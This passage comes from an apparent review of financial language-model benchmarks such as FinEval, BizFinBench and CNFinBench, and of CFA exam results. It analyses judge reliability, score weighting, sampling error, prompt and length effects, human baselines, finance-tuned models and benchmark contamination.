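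Ding and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.74 for CNFinBench, after three financial experts marked 10% of the open-ended items. This is decent support for their judges, but an average can hide weak tasks, and kappa does not show which mistakes the judges miss. If a judge misses 30% of the unacceptable answers and never fails a good one, the measured failure rate will be 4% when the true rate is 5.7%. A financial firm with a limit of 5% would then approve a system that it should reject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on how to allow for a judge's errors when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. This requires some answers marked by people.

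Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BizFinBench*, try to improve the judge itself. BizFinBench is a Chinese test that they built mostly from questions that people had typed into a stock-information app. Their marking method, IteraJudge, has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the answer once for each quality on a list, such as getting the trend right and then matching the data. Each rewrite starts from the previous one.
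2. The last version becomes the standard for that answer.
3. The judge sees the question, the original answer, the last version and the list of qualities, and gives a score according to how far the original falls short.

The original answer is *y*₀. The model revises *y*ₖ₋₁ for quality *k* to produce *y*ₖ, and after *K* rewrites the judge compares *y*₀ with the final version.

Suppose a table shows that Baidu's shares closed at $86.42 on 1 August and $84.62 on 30 August, and a model writes that they rose in August and ended the month at about $86. The first rewrite changes "rose" to "fell", and the second corrects the closing price. The judge can then compare the original with the corrected text, which is easier than finding the mistakes unaided. The rewriting is the weak point, because the original scores too high if the rewriter overlooks the wrong price, and a correct answer loses marks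 if the rewriter introduces an error.

Lu and colleagues tested IteraJudge with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the experts put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. With GPT-4o as the judge, IteraJudge raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.57 on descriptions of financial data and from 0.80 to 0.87 on the use of financial tools. It also raised the correlation for the three other judges they tried, on both tasks. The improvement is consistent, but all the answers came from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.57 is only moderate agreement. The tool-use figures may also rest on very few cases. All eight are multiples of 1/60, as they would be if the researchers had ranked only nine items without ties.

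### GPT-4o as author, judge and candidate

In FinEval, GPT-4o drafted the reference answers for the industry and agent tasks, and experts then reviewed the drafts. GPT-4o also marked the answers to the agent tasks and was one of the 19 models compared.

This could favour GPT-4o in several ways. ROUGE-L rewards answers that share its phrasing, and a judge may give higher scores to text in its own style. Mistakes are a more serious concern. If GPT-4o gets a rule wrong, the same error may appear in its draft and in its own answer, and it may miss the error when judging. A model that gets the rule right would then lose marks.

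GPT-4o's three roles are a flaw in the design, but the published scores show little sign that they gave it a large advantage. It came first on the industry tasks with 61.3, only 0.1 points ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and was 13th on the four industry tasks with longer answers. On the agent tasks, where it marked its own work, it got 73.9 and Claude got 79.3. The agent tasks also have a small weight in the total. Even if GPT-4o had given itself ten points too many on all of them, its total would be only 0.7 points too high, and it would still be in second place.

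In CNFinBench, Ding and colleagues average the marks given by three models from different companies, and avoid using a model to judge itself. This is better than relying on one model that also marks its own answers, but a judge may still favour a related model, such as a smaller one from the same family. BizFinBench used GPT-4o as its only judge and also tested it as a candidate. GPT-4o came first in describing financial data with 98.84, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 98.62. Even with an impartial judge, a lead of 0.2 points would be too small to show that GPT-4o was better.

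### Four parts, one total

Because FinEval weights its parts by item count, the academic questions carry 56% of the total, security 20%, industry 17% and the agent tasks 7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the calculation is:

(4,661 × 73.9 + 1,434 × 60.6 + 1,640 × 78.1 + 616 × 79.3) / 8,351 = 72.84

The published total is 72.9, and rounding probably accounts for the difference. A model that improves by ten points on the exam questions gains 5.6 points in the total, while the same improvement on the agent tasks adds only 0.7. These weights reflect how many items the team could find or write for each part, not any view of what matters in finance.

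Weighting the four parts differently would change the ranking. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, is third in the published table with 69.4, largely because of its exam score. If the parts counted equally, it would drop to fifth, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. A bank that wants a model for agent work should look at the agent scores instead of the total.

The parts also use different scales. Guessing at random scores about 25 on the four-option questions, while an excellent adviser's answers might score only 24 on ROUGE-L. The total can be used to compare models that took the same test, but it isn't the percentage of financial work that a model does correctly.

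Simple mistakes in the tables can matter as much as the choice of weights. InternLM2.5-20B, a Chinese open model, has zero-shot scores of 59.8, 61.6, 64.9 and 62.1 in the four academic subject groups, but its published academic average is 54.7, which is impossible because an average can't be lower than every score in it. If the four group scores are right, the average should be about 62, and the model would move from tenth place overall to seventh.

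### Sampling error

FinEval's 20% test sample has about 1,670 items, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. If each item is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* items is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 73% on 1,670 items has a standard error of 1.09 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±2 points (1.96 standard errors). ROUGE-L and the judge also give partial marks, which vary less than all-or-nothing marks with the same average, so ±2 is if anything slightly too wide for sampling error.

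The comparison with people used only 260 items, so a score of 76% has a margin of error of about ±5 points. This margin accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not in which people took part.

A gap between two scores has a wider margin than either score, because both are uncertain. The table treats the two scores as independent.

| Comparison in FinEval | Gap in points | 95% margin | Does the gap survive? |
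|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 1.0 | 3.0 | No |
| GPT-4o over Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5 | 3.1 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Qwen2.5-72B | 3.5 | 3.1 | Narrowly |
| Qwen2.5-7B over XuanYuan3-70B | 3.2 | 3.3 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over XuanYuan3-70B | 13.8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Human experts over GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.7 | Yes |

The large gaps between models are reliable, such as Claude's clear lead on this test over XuanYuan3-70B, the best of the finance-tuned models. The headline result, Claude's first place, is unreliable. The narrow result for Claude and Qwen2.5-72B also deserves some doubt, because 19 models make 171 pairs, and eight or nine would show a "significant" gap by chance even if all the models were equally good.

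The experts' lead over GPT-4o is 9.2 points on the academic and security questions together. On security alone it is five points, 86.8 against 81.8, and even if half of the 260 questions were on security, the margin of error on that gap would be nearly nine points. Guo and colleagues write that some models are very close to experts in this area, but there are too few questions to tell a small gap from no gap or a ten-point one. The margin of error also doesn't account for a possible difference in difficulty. The researchers picked relatively easy questions for the human participants, while the models' scores in the comparison are identical to those from the main test. If the models took the full test, the experts' true lead is probably smaller.

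Because all the models answer the same questions, a tester can compare two of them more precisely by looking only at the items on which they differ. Miller recommends such paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), along with publishing the standard errors. Claude's one-point lead over GPT-4o would be statistically significant in a paired test only if the two models differed on fewer than about 4% of the items, which is unlikely. GPT-4o's 2.5-point lead over Qwen2.5-72B would be significant if they differed on fewer than about 27%, which is quite possible. Readers can't run this test themselves because FinEval's tables contain only averages.

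Asking each question several times helps too, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. Without averaging, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 tasks, where the standard error of a 50% score is four points, but pairing and averaging together reduce it to one or two. Repeated answers should not be counted as new questions, however, because three answers to one tax question provide much less information than answers to three different ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, standard errors that allow for such repetition can be more than three times as large as the simple ones.

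In a review of 445 language model benchmarks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Reported standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60%. If the margins of error in the table above were too small by that much, Claude's lead over Qwen2.5-72B would no longer be statistically significant.

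### Prompts, length limits and lost answers

More questions reduce sampling error but don't correct for test conditions that favour some models. One of FinEval's industry tasks is to extract the details of an event from a news report. With zero-shot prompts, Qwen2.5-72B scored 32.3 and GPT-4o scored 78.2. With five solved examples, Qwen2.5-72B rose to 64.3, and with examples plus chain of thought it reached 80.1, slightly above GPT-4o's 79.0. Qwen2.5-72B could evidently do the task, but it probably needed the examples to learn how the benchmark's builders wanted the details written, which a bank could explain in its own prompt.

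The same prompt change can raise a model's score on one part of a test and lower it on another. With five examples and chain of thought, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved from 62.7 to 69.6 on the academic questions but fell from 71.7 to 44.0 on security, although both parts use four-option questions. On network security it scored 22.2, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing. The scores alone don't show whether the longer reasoning confused the model or the scoring program failed to find the chosen letter in a longer text.

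Rewording the prompt also changes scores. When Ding and colleagues reworded the prompts for a fifth of the items in CNFinBench, the scores of six models changed by 3.6 points on average. Their ranking stayed almost the same, but 3.6 points is more than the gap between first and third place in FinEval.

A limit on answer length may matter even more. Ding and colleagues allowed each model 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for all but the multi-turn tasks. GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, scored 2.8 on certification exams and 1.8 on loan analysis, where most of the other models scored above 70. It scored 88.0 on calling software functions and 82.7 on database queries, so it is unlikely to be a weak model overall. A possible explanation is that it wrote out its reasoning first and reached the limit before stating an answer, so the scoring program found nothing to mark.

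This explanation is plausible but not established. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, scored 65.1 on the same exams under the same limit and had the best score in financial calculation, 91.4. The two models may differ in how much they write, or GLM-4.5 may have put its answers in a form that the program couldn't read. Testing the explanation would require counting the answers that stopped at the limit and repeating the test with a higher one. Until then, the score of 2.8 is a result for GLM-4.5 in this set-up and little evidence of whether it knows the rules for selling funds.

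A newer test produced a similarly puzzling result. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models first for the answer alone and then for the reasoning as well. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 39.5% to 13.7% when it had to give its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 41.5% to 50.4%. The researchers conclude that chain of thought exposed flaws in most models' reasoning.

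Their examples can be explained in other ways. In one, Claude had to pick the news items that explained a jump in the share price of the retailer Baida Group. It gave the correct items, 6, 12 and 13, when asked only for the answer, but listed 2, 10, 11 and 13 when asked for an analysis too. The required format put the item numbers before the analysis, so the model may have had to choose them before any visible reasoning. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also say Claude invented items 10 and 11, but both appear in the question as they print it.

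In another example, Claude had to match statements to earlier conversations about screening Chinese shares. Its answer instead discussed the supply chain of Cotti Coffee, the topic of an unrelated item in the same benchmark. The model may have invented this, as the researchers believe, or their software may have attached the answer to the wrong question. Mix-ups, truncation, failures to read the answer or a real loss of ability could have caused the drop from 39.5% to 13.7%. The published material doesn't establish any of these causes.

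Strict answer formats can also hide correct work. In one item, Grok-4, a model from the American company xAI, had to work out how much a carbon producer's total assets would have changed in a year. It found the right figures and calculated correctly, but put a different number in the answer field and got no marks. This is a real failure for an automated system that reads only that field, but would be a small one for an analyst who reads the whole reply. The numerical items also differ in the units they expect. The reference answer to the asset question is −0.0334, a decimal, while the reference answer for a growth rate in another item is 41.5977, apparently a percentage. A model that reports the right growth in the wrong unit could lose the mark, depending on how the program compares numbers.

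In the first BizFinBench, Lu and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and required a fixed format with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. They acknowledge that their program sometimes failed to find an answer, so the reported accuracy is roughly a lower limit, and they estimate that differences in format add an error of about 2%. The gap between the top two models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, is smaller than that, at 0.8 points. Some individual scores also look suspicious. On explaining sudden moves in share prices, the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 73.1, while the large version, with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 16.3. The program may have failed to find many of the large model's answers, which a tester could check by reading a few dozen of them.

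## How well do models do, and how do they compare with people and with finance-trained models?

The best models now score above 95% on several professional finance exams, so these exams can hardly distinguish between them. Scores on Chinese knowledge tests were much lower until recently. In 2023, GPT-4 scored close to 70% on the first version of FinEval. In 2024, Nie and colleagues tested 50 models on CFinBench, which is harder than FinEval, and the highest average was 60.16%. On the enlarged version of FinEval, which came out later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest total, 72.9. All three scores are out of date, because developers have since replaced these models several times.

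In July 2025, the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group tested a newer generation of models on FinEval's exam questions. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 81.3% for OpenAI's o1 and 74.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Even Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 76.3%.

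Different teams report different scores for the same model. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on these questions in tests by Guo and colleagues, 74.3% in tests by Zheng and colleagues, and 70.7% in *FinTeam* (2025), a paper on a system of cooperating financial models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 69.7% in Guo's tests and 76.6% in Zheng's. A rise of up to seven points can therefore come from the prompt or the choice of questions. DeepSeek-R1's lead of almost 11 points over GPT-4o is a safer measure of progress because both scores come from the same team.

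### Do exams still separate the best models?

The clearest history of model performance comes from the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which lead to an international qualification for investment professionals. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about longer cases, and Level III adds written answers. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new models on 980 questions from mock papers. The table shows the models' results, in per cent, when they had to reason step by step.

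| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 |

To pass Level I, a model needed 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. Level II required 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic, and Level III required an average of 63% across its two parts. ChatGPT failed all three levels, GPT-4 failed Level III, and every reasoning model passed all three. The thresholds come from earlier studies and, for Level III, from an exam-preparation website's estimate, but the newer models passed by such wide margins that shifting the thresholds a few points would not change their results. *Advanced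 Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) set the Level III threshold at 65% and also found that many leading models passed, although their essay scores varied a good deal.

At Level I, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 16 of the 540 questions wrong, GPT-5 got 18 wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21 wrong. A spread of five questions is far too small to rank the three models, particularly since some of the exam's reference answers may be wrong. One question marked wrong for GPT-5 concerns Modigliani and Miller's first proposition, which states that, without taxes, a company's value doesn't depend on its mix of debt and equity. GPT-5 chose the statement that a higher cost of equity exactly offsets the greater use of cheaper debt. The reference answer is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt rises. GPT-5 rejected that option on the grounds that it belongs to the second proposition, and textbooks usually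 put it there too.

Professional ethics is still a weak topic for the models. At Level II, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models got 17 to 21% of the ethics questions wrong, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 got 46% wrong. In one case, an analyst and his supervisor build a portfolio model in their own time and show it to their employer, who has no use for it. They then sell it to an outside manager and tell the employer about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the professional standards because they had not obtained written consent beforehand, but the reference answer is that neither had. An assistant that made only overly strict mistakes like this one would annoy users more than harm them. There are only 24 ethics questions at this level, so each one changes a model's error rate by about four percentage points.

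Level III seems to separate the models better, but its scores are the least reliable. Another model, o4-mini, marked the written answers, and Patel and colleagues warn that models used this way tend to favour long answers. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when the prompt asked for its reasoning, and longer answers may explain some of that gain. On 12 multiple-choice questions about measuring investment performance, GPT-5 got three right and Gemini 3.0 Pro got four, while the much older GPT-4 got eight. Guessing among the three options would get four right on average. GPT-4 is unlikely to know more about this topic than the newer models, so the questions, which come from a commercial exam-preparation company, should be checked.

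The best recent evidence on Chinese exams comes from a 2026 competition. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams answered 200 questions in the style of China's accountancy exam without seeing the reference answers. The top five teams scored 96.5%, 92%, 92%, 87% and 77%. These scores are for whole systems. The winner combined Google's Gemini with Google Search, and one of the teams at 92% used a second model to check the formulas, accounting standards and policy dates in GPT-5.5's answers. The team at 77% simply gave GPT-5.2 the questions without examples.

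*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on that last figure, because the competition took its Chinese questions from that paper's collection. GPT-5.2 scored 80.2% on all 574 of them. The two results agree well and suggest that a strong model working alone still missed about one Chinese accountancy question in five in early 2026. However, Dai and colleagues deliberately picked difficult questions, so a real exam paper might be easier. Search could have helped the winner find the relevant rule, or the question itself, since the collection was already public.

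A few of the Chinese scores in RealFin are not credible. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 8.9%, and the finance-tuned DianJin-R1-32B scored 13.8%. Guessing would give about 26%, and both models scored above 67% on altered versions of the questions. The scoring program probably lost many of their answers, so these two scores are not evidence of the models' financial knowledge.

*JFinBench* (2026) avoids old questions by using the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial certification exams. The two leading proprietary models scored between 96 and 100 on every exam except the one for tax accountants. The best open-weight model, which a firm can download and run itself, scored 12 points below the best proprietary one. All the models improved when they could use tools, and the gap shrank to about four points. Japanese results do not carry over directly to Chinese law, but GPT-4 was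 also weak on tax on C-Eval in 2023. In both countries, tax depends on detailed local rules that change often.

In *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.8% on questions modelled on CFA Level I, GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% and GPT-5.4 only 73.2%. The paper treats such gaps as a sign that exam-style questions distinguish models well. But GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5.2 and matched it on an exam for technical analysts, with 85.7% against 85.3%. The settings or answer format are a more plausible cause of its low score than a loss of basic investment knowledge. Without GPT-5.4, the spread is much smaller.

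A bank choosing among the top few proprietary models will therefore learn little from another multiple-choice exam. The exams are still somewhat useful for comparing open-weight models, which matter to firms that cannot send client data to an outside provider. They can also expose a weakness in tax or another area of local law if the tester reports scores for each subject separately.

### FinEval's human comparison

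Guo and colleagues also tested people on 260 relatively easy multiple-choice questions from the academic and security parts of FinEval. Three undergraduates who had never studied finance or security represented laypeople. The experts were doctoral students in finance, who answered the academic questions, and security specialists with more than five years' experience, who answered the security questions. None of the participants had seen FinEval before.

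| | Academic | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 35.1 | 26.0 | 30.1 |
| Experts | 84.9 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.7 | 81.8 | 75.8 |

The undergraduates' result is useful mainly as a check on the questions. The students did no better than chance on security and only a little better on finance, so people evidently can't find the answers through common sense or clues in the wording. The result is a poor guide to how models compare with the public, because three students of similar age and education cannot represent bank customers, some of whom have dealt with mortgages and pensions for decades. The students' scores are also a very low baseline, which even ChatGLM3-6B, one of the weakest models in the study, beat on both parts.

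The experts' average of 85.9 combines the finance students' score in finance with the security specialists' score in security, whereas each model answered both sets of questions. A finance student who also took the security questions would probably have a much lower average. This compares one model with a small team, which is reasonable for a firm that employs both kinds of specialist but less so for a claim about "the human level".

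Guo and colleagues do not give the number of experts or the spread of their scores. If there were three experts and their scores had a standard deviation of five points, the 95% margin for the average would be about 12 points either way (4.3 × 5/√3, where 4.3 is the usual multiplier for a sample of three). The true average for such experts could then lie anywhere from about 73 to 98, which includes the best models' 76. Sampling error in the questions adds further uncertainty. The study supports the claim that these particular experts beat the 2024 models on these questions, but it does not establish the size of the lead for finance professionals in general.

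Doctoral students are also an odd choice for a test with so many licensing questions. They probably know more economic theory than a working accountant but less about this year's tax rules. A better human baseline would come from testing a few dozen people who had recently passed each exam and publishing their individual scores. The later BizFinBench.v2 includes an expert score, but on customers' questions rather than exam papers.

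The experts have probably lost their lead on exam questions since then. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9% in 2025, the same as the finance students, who had an easier selection of questions. DeepSeek-R1 may still have been slightly behind, because Zheng and colleagues' set-up produced scores about three to seven points higher than Guo and colleagues' for the models that both teams tested. The results from the CFA and the Japanese exams make it unlikely that the leading models of late 2026 are still behind.

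### Do finance-tuned models do better?

Models with extra financial training scored lower than general models in these comparisons, although one might expect them to do better. In Guo and colleagues' results, XuanYuan3-70B, the best of the five finance-tuned models, got 55.2% of the academic questions right, while Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of about the same size, got 69.7%. Zheng and colleagues found nearly the same gap, 62.6% against 76.6%. The gap was only about nine points on FinanceIQ, perhaps because Du Xiaoman makes both that test and XuanYuan. Dai and colleagues report that finance-specific models did worst overall on their accountancy and CFA questions.

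Guo and colleagues offer several explanations:

- Most developers of finance-tuned models start from an existing general model, and the extra training can damage some of its earlier abilities.
- Many of the weaker ones come from universities or small organisations with little computing power. They use LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains only a small number of added ones.
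- Their developers have not updated them, so they still rest on older base models.

The last two explanations fit DISC-FinLLM, a university model from October 2023, better than they fit XuanYuan3-70B. XuanYuan3-70B comes from a large company, and its version dates from September 2024, the same month as Qwen2.5-72B. But these two models have different bases, and Qwen's may have been much stronger than XuanYuan's before any financial training. The 14-point gap can help a firm choose between them, but it is not a clean test of whether financial tuning works.

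To measure the effect of financial training, a tester has to compare a finance-trained model with its base model, using the same questions and prompts. Zheng and colleagues did this with Agentar-Fin-R1, which Ant Group built by further training Alibaba's Qwen3 models on financial problems with worked reasoning. On FinEval's exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 76.3% to 85.1%, and the 32-billion-parameter version from 80.5% to 87.7%. On FinanceIQ, they gained 11 and nine points respectively. The extra training hardly reduced general ability. The larger model lost 1.6 points on a mathematics test and gained about five on a set of very hard science questions.

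Part of the method was to give more weight in training to the kinds of task that the model found difficult. For each kind, the team first computed a weight *w*:

w = α(1 − p) + β × max(0, r − p) + γ

Here *p* is how often the model finds a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts, *r* is the average for several other models, and α, β and γ are settings that the developer chooses. Suppose α and β are 1 and γ is 0.1. If the model succeeds on 40% of tax problems and the others average 70%, tax gets a weight of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the model succeeds on 90% of news classification problems and the others average 85%, news classification gets a weight of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. A mistake on a tax problem then counts five times as much during training as a mistake on a news classification problem.

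With this method, training on about 30,000 examples, a tenth of the full set, raised the small model's FinEval score by 5.7 points. Such a quick gain may mean that the base model already had much of the knowledge and mostly learned to apply it to this sort of question. The developers tested their own product and kept adding data for task types on which it fell short of a target, though they removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks. The gains are therefore best read as what a well-funded company can achieve on the kinds of tests it had in mind during development.

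*FinTeam* reports a much smaller gain from tuning Qwen2.5-7B to act as a financial consultant. The model's FinEval score rose from 66.4% to 68.5%. The paper says the training data did not resemble FinEval, which makes this a fairer test of general financial knowledge, but a gain of two points is close to the sampling error even for FinEval's full test set.

Tuning can also do harm on tasks outside the training material. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, compared four small finance-tuned models with their bases on company reports in English, French and Greek. The models had to:

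1. pick out the financial figures and classify them;
2. choose the accounting concept that several marked figures share;
3. find every figure that belongs to a given concept;
4. spot the one excerpt in four that expresses a different concept.

All four tuned models did worse than their bases on the first, second and fourth tasks. On the third, Fin-R1, which comes partly from the FinEval team, improved by almost ten points.

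| Tuned model | Base model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentar-Fin-R1-8B | Qwen3-8B | FinEval exam questions | 76.3 | 85.1 |
| *FinTeam*'s consultant | Qwen2.5-7B | FinEval | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Fin-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Find every figure for a concept | 57.0 | 66.8 |
| Fin-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Choose the shared concept | 88.3 | 82.7 |
| Fin-o1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Choose the shared concept | 94.2 | 87.3 |
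| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | Qwen3-8B | Spot the different excerpt | 68.7 | 45.7 |

Some of these losses have little to do with financial knowledge. ODA-Fin-RL-8B gave no valid answer to 43% of the items in the last row, mostly because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. It got about 80% of the rest right, compared with 68.7% for its base model, although the items it finished may have been easier. The missing answers would still be a problem for a firm using the model, but a higher limit might fix that more cheaply than retraining.

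*FinReasoning* (2026) also suggests that narrow training may hurt performance. Fin-R1 scored about 36 on explaining errors in financial research, while Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, scored about 67. But Qwen3-8B is newer than Fin-R1's base model, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

The evidence for extra financial training is thus mixed. Such training can clearly raise exam scores, but the gain depends mostly on how close the test is to the training. The strongest practical argument for it may be cost. The 8-billion-parameter Agentar model matched DeepSeek-R1 on FinEval, although DeepSeek-R1 has more than 80 times as many parameters, and a bank could run the smaller model on its own machines. But a later general model may catch up without special training, and the bank would then have to decide whether to pay for tuning again.

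Newer finance-tuned models are designed less for exams. In September 2026 Ant Group released Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, which it made by further training its general model, Ling-3.0-flash, on financial data. Ant's model card, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, lists 124 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and describes the model as a tool for financial research. CMOtech Asia's list of benchmarks from Ant's announcement includes tests of financial search, agent work and spreadsheets. One of the benchmarks, FinFIRST, is Ant's own.

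Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave the model 23 on its general Intelligence Index and 24 on its Finance & Accounting Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ant Group's Free Finance AI Model Lands on the Efficiency Frontier* (2026). The two indexes use different tasks, so the one-point difference does not show that the model is better at finance than at other things. A 24 on the finance index also cannot be compared with an 85 on FinEval. To find out what the financial training added, a tester would have to run Ling-3.0-flash on the same finance tasks and compare the scores.

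## Has the model seen the questions, and are the answers still right?

Most of FinEval's exam questions come from mock papers and textbooks that circulate publicly, often on the web. Developers train language models largely on web text, so a model's training data may include some of these questions with their answers. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination.

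Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to each next word in its training text. If a web page prints the question about Mr Zhang's opportunity cost followed by "Answer: A", training makes "A" more likely after that wording. With enough copies in the training text, the model will choose A even if it could not work out the cost itself.

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a test's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. It gets all of the memorised questions right and 70% of the others:

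0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76

The leak adds six points to its score.

Test items can enter training data in several ways, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or a blog post or teaching handout that discusses a question. Question sets used for further training may contain close copies of test items, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their models' scores. Questions from public exams are especially likely to end up in training data, because students and training colleges copy and explain them whether or not a benchmark uses them.

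Releasing the answers makes this worse, because it puts each question and its answer in the same file. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, so a developer who blocks the original file may still collect a copy. FinEval's builders withheld the test answers in 2023, but this protects a question only if the answer key to the original mock exam is hard to find. If Guo and colleagues sampled their 2025 test set from all the academic questions, about 28% of the questions they drew already had public answers.

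Contamination can also be accidental. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the model's training data contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, some of them machine-translated into German. Outsiders found the questions by examining the published data. The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout training and had seen no suspicious jump. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders could not have found a similar leak in their models this way.

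### How much a leak is worth

Researchers can measure how much leaked questions raise scores by leaking a test on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B once on clean exercises and once on a mix that also contained three copies of each of six science and mathematics tests. The leaked tests raised the average score on those six from 42.5% to 53.3%. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive contamination raised accuracy by more than 50 points in some cases.

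Leaks in released models are harder to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved questions and a new one, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a school science test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong.

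This correction is probably too harsh. The published figures imply that ERNIE also got about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions that it did not reproduce, and about 86% of the remaining GSM8K questions, so it could perhaps have solved most of the leaked questions without having seen them. The researchers' strict matching rule ignores paraphrases, so it may also have missed further leaks. The true gain from the leak could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 17 points. None of the 20 benchmarks is financial.

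Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured a similar effect in finance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2020–2022 data about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, then tested it on the first half of 2022, which was part of the training period. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.2%, which on its own would have made the training look successful, but accuracy on data outside the training set fell by about a fifth of its earlier level.

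### Looking for traces

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen the questions is to search its training text for strings of words from the test. Usually only the model's developer can do this, and the search misses paraphrases and translations. It would also work poorly for CFLUE and CFinBench, because their builders had GPT-4 reword many of the questions, and a search for the new wording would not find the original exam paper.

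Outsiders have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it has seen the questions. One method, described in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), gives the model a question and its first options, then compares the next option the model writes with the real one. An exact match is good evidence of a leak when the option is an odd wrong answer, but not when it is a stock phrase such as "all of the above".

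The order of a question's options can also reveal a leak. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and a model that has memorised the question may assign the highest probability to the published one. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) used this method to flag a C-Eval question about the poet Lu You for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, but not for Meta's LLaMA2-7B. However, the published order will rank first by chance once in 24 times, which would produce about 194 false alarms on FinEval's 4,661 academic questions for a model that had seen none of them. Questions that list amounts from smallest to largest could add more, because that order is common in any text.

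A simpler version of the method is to shuffle the answer options and check whether accuracy falls. A fall is weak evidence of memorisation, because order alone can affect scores, for example if a model favours a particular letter (*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, 2024).

Testers can also change the facts in a question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes one number in each mathematics problem and checks whether the model's answer changes too. If Mr Zhang's savings earned 2% a month instead of 1%, his opportunity cost would be 3,000 yuan, and a model that still answered 2,000 would probably be repeating a memorised answer.

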